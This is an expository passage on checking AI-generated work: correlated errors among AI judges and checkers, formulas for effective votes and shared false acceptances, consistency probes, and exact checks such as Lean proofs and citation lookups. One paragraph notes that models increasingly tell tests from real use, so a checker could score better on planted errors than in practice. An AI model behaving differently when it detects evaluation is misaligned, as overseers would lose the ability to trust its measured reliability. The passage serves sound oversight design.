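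The pattern is similar in law. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. But at least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, so if people reviewed every disagreement, as suggested earlier, at most 1.6% of questions would escape review with a unanimous wrong answer.

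Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much independent information a panel of AI judges provides. The formula is

Effective votes = *k* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1) × *φ*)

where *k* is the number of judges and *φ* is the average correlation between their errors. If their errors are unrelated, *φ* is 0 and nine judges provide nine votes. If they always make the same mistakes, *φ* is 1 and they provide one. Kohli measured a correlation of 0.391 among nine models from seven companies, which gives 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 votes. However many such models joined the panel, it could not exceed about 2.6.

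The nine models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. When they all agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. If their errors had been independent, unanimous agreement would almost never have been wrong. Some of the answers marked wrong are debatable, because the answer key was the majority view of 100 people who often disagreed. But human judges' errors were less alike than the models', and Kohli puts the judges' effective number of votes on the same material at 5.8.

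*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of three leading models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people in earlier research. Errors can be correlated without a shared blind spot, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster will be wrong in the same direction. Even so, the gap between models and people is large enough that asking a second model for a forecast adds little.

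Choosing a checker from a different company helps less than one might expect. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) give a more general version of the earlier formula for two readers, which allows for different error rates. The share of false claims that both checkers accept is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares that each accepts and *ρ* is again the correlation between their errors. Suppose one checker accepts 10% of false claims and the other 5%. If their errors are independent, both accept 0.5%. If the better checker's errors are all errors that the other makes too, both accept 5%, ten times as many.

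In one of their comparisons of 15 open-weight models, pairing models from different families reduced the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. In the example, that would lower the share that both checkers accept from 2.9% to 2.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but halving the second checker's error rate to 2.5% would lower it to 1.9%, so improving a checker's accuracy can help more than choosing a more different checker. In the actual data, different-family pairs accepted 8.9% of false claims and same-family pairs accepted 9.8%. With another method of reading the models' judgements, the different-family pairs did slightly worse.

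Gorbett and colleagues also propose a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask each model separately about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. A model that accepts both must be wrong about one of them. If two models accept both claims, they must share an error. A law firm could ask its checkers whether a case held that a deadline was paused and, separately, whether it held that the deadline was not paused. This method gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it misses cases where models consistently accept the false claim and reject the true one.

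Planted errors can reveal more about a checker, as they do with human reviewers, but they have to resemble ordinary work. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) finds that models distinguish tests from real use more often than they did a year earlier. A checker that recognises an artificial test could score better on it than in practice.

A citation lookup largely avoids these correlations because it checks a record the writer did not produce. An invented case that two models both rate as plausible will still be missing from the database. Software that also judges whether a case supports a claim loses part of this advantage because, even with the real text, it may misread a confusing passage in the same way as the model that wrote the brief.

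### Checks that ignore the prose

In one version of the Google DeepMind mathematics experiment, a simple program replaced the AI judge. It compared the solver's final answer with the correct one and ignored the explanation, so a persuasive wrong answer earned nothing. This version reached a peak accuracy of 77.3%, the highest of the three. But the program needed the correct answer in advance, and it would have accepted a correct answer reached by bad reasoning.

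A *proof checker* such as Lean removes both limitations for mathematics. The author writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a small program tests whether every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. For example, to prove that the sum of two even numbers is even, the author defines an even number as twice some whole number and writes the two numbers as 2*j* and 2*k*. The program then checks that their sum equals 2(*j* + *k*) and that this fits the definition.

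Writing "clearly" before a false step does not affect whether a proof checker accepts it, and neither does the author's reputation or ability. A more capable model can find longer and stranger proofs, but unless the checker has a bug, the model cannot get an invalid proof accepted by explaining it better. Checking more output takes more computing time but no more attention from readers.

People still have to check that the formal theorem matches what its author claims. In Lean, for example, dividing a number by zero gives zero by convention, so a carelessly worded theorem about division can be provable without meaning what a mathematician would expect. This check is manageable because the statement and its definitions are usually much shorter than the proof. But a reader who sees that the computer has accepted the proof may skip the check, which would be an omission error.

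Such a checker cannot verify most professional work because nobody can state precisely what would make the work correct. A formal proof settling the time-limit dispute in *Mata* would need formal versions of the treaty, the bankruptcy code and the relevant decisions. The parties disagreed about what those sources meant, so choosing the formal versions would have decided much of the dispute. Some legal tests, such as whether an inquiry was "reasonable under the circumstances", deliberately leave room for judgement. A diagnosis depends on uncertain evidence about a particular patient, and no set of axioms can settle it.

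Having a model translate a brief into formal language would not solve this. The checker could confirm that the conclusion followed from the translated premises, but the translation might leave out an exception or give a word the wrong meaning. A reviewer would have to compare the formal version with the original sources, which is the kind of careful reading they were trying to avoid.

Some parts of ordinary documents can still be checked exactly, such as whether a quotation matches the opinion it cites or a filing date falls within a fixed period. Institutions can also make more of a document checkable by changing its form. A court could require a brief to quote, for each legal proposition, the sentence or two from the cited case that support it. Software would confirm that the quotation appears in the case, and a person would judge whether it supports the proposition.

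At the earlier figures of 30 minutes to find a passage and two minutes to check a supplied one, this would cut the reading for a brief with 30 citations from 15 hours to one. But a genuine passage can still mislead if it comes from a dissent or leaves out a qualification in the next sentence. The reader would need a link to the passage in context, and the court or firm could require a full reading of a few cases, chosen at random after the author had finished the brief.
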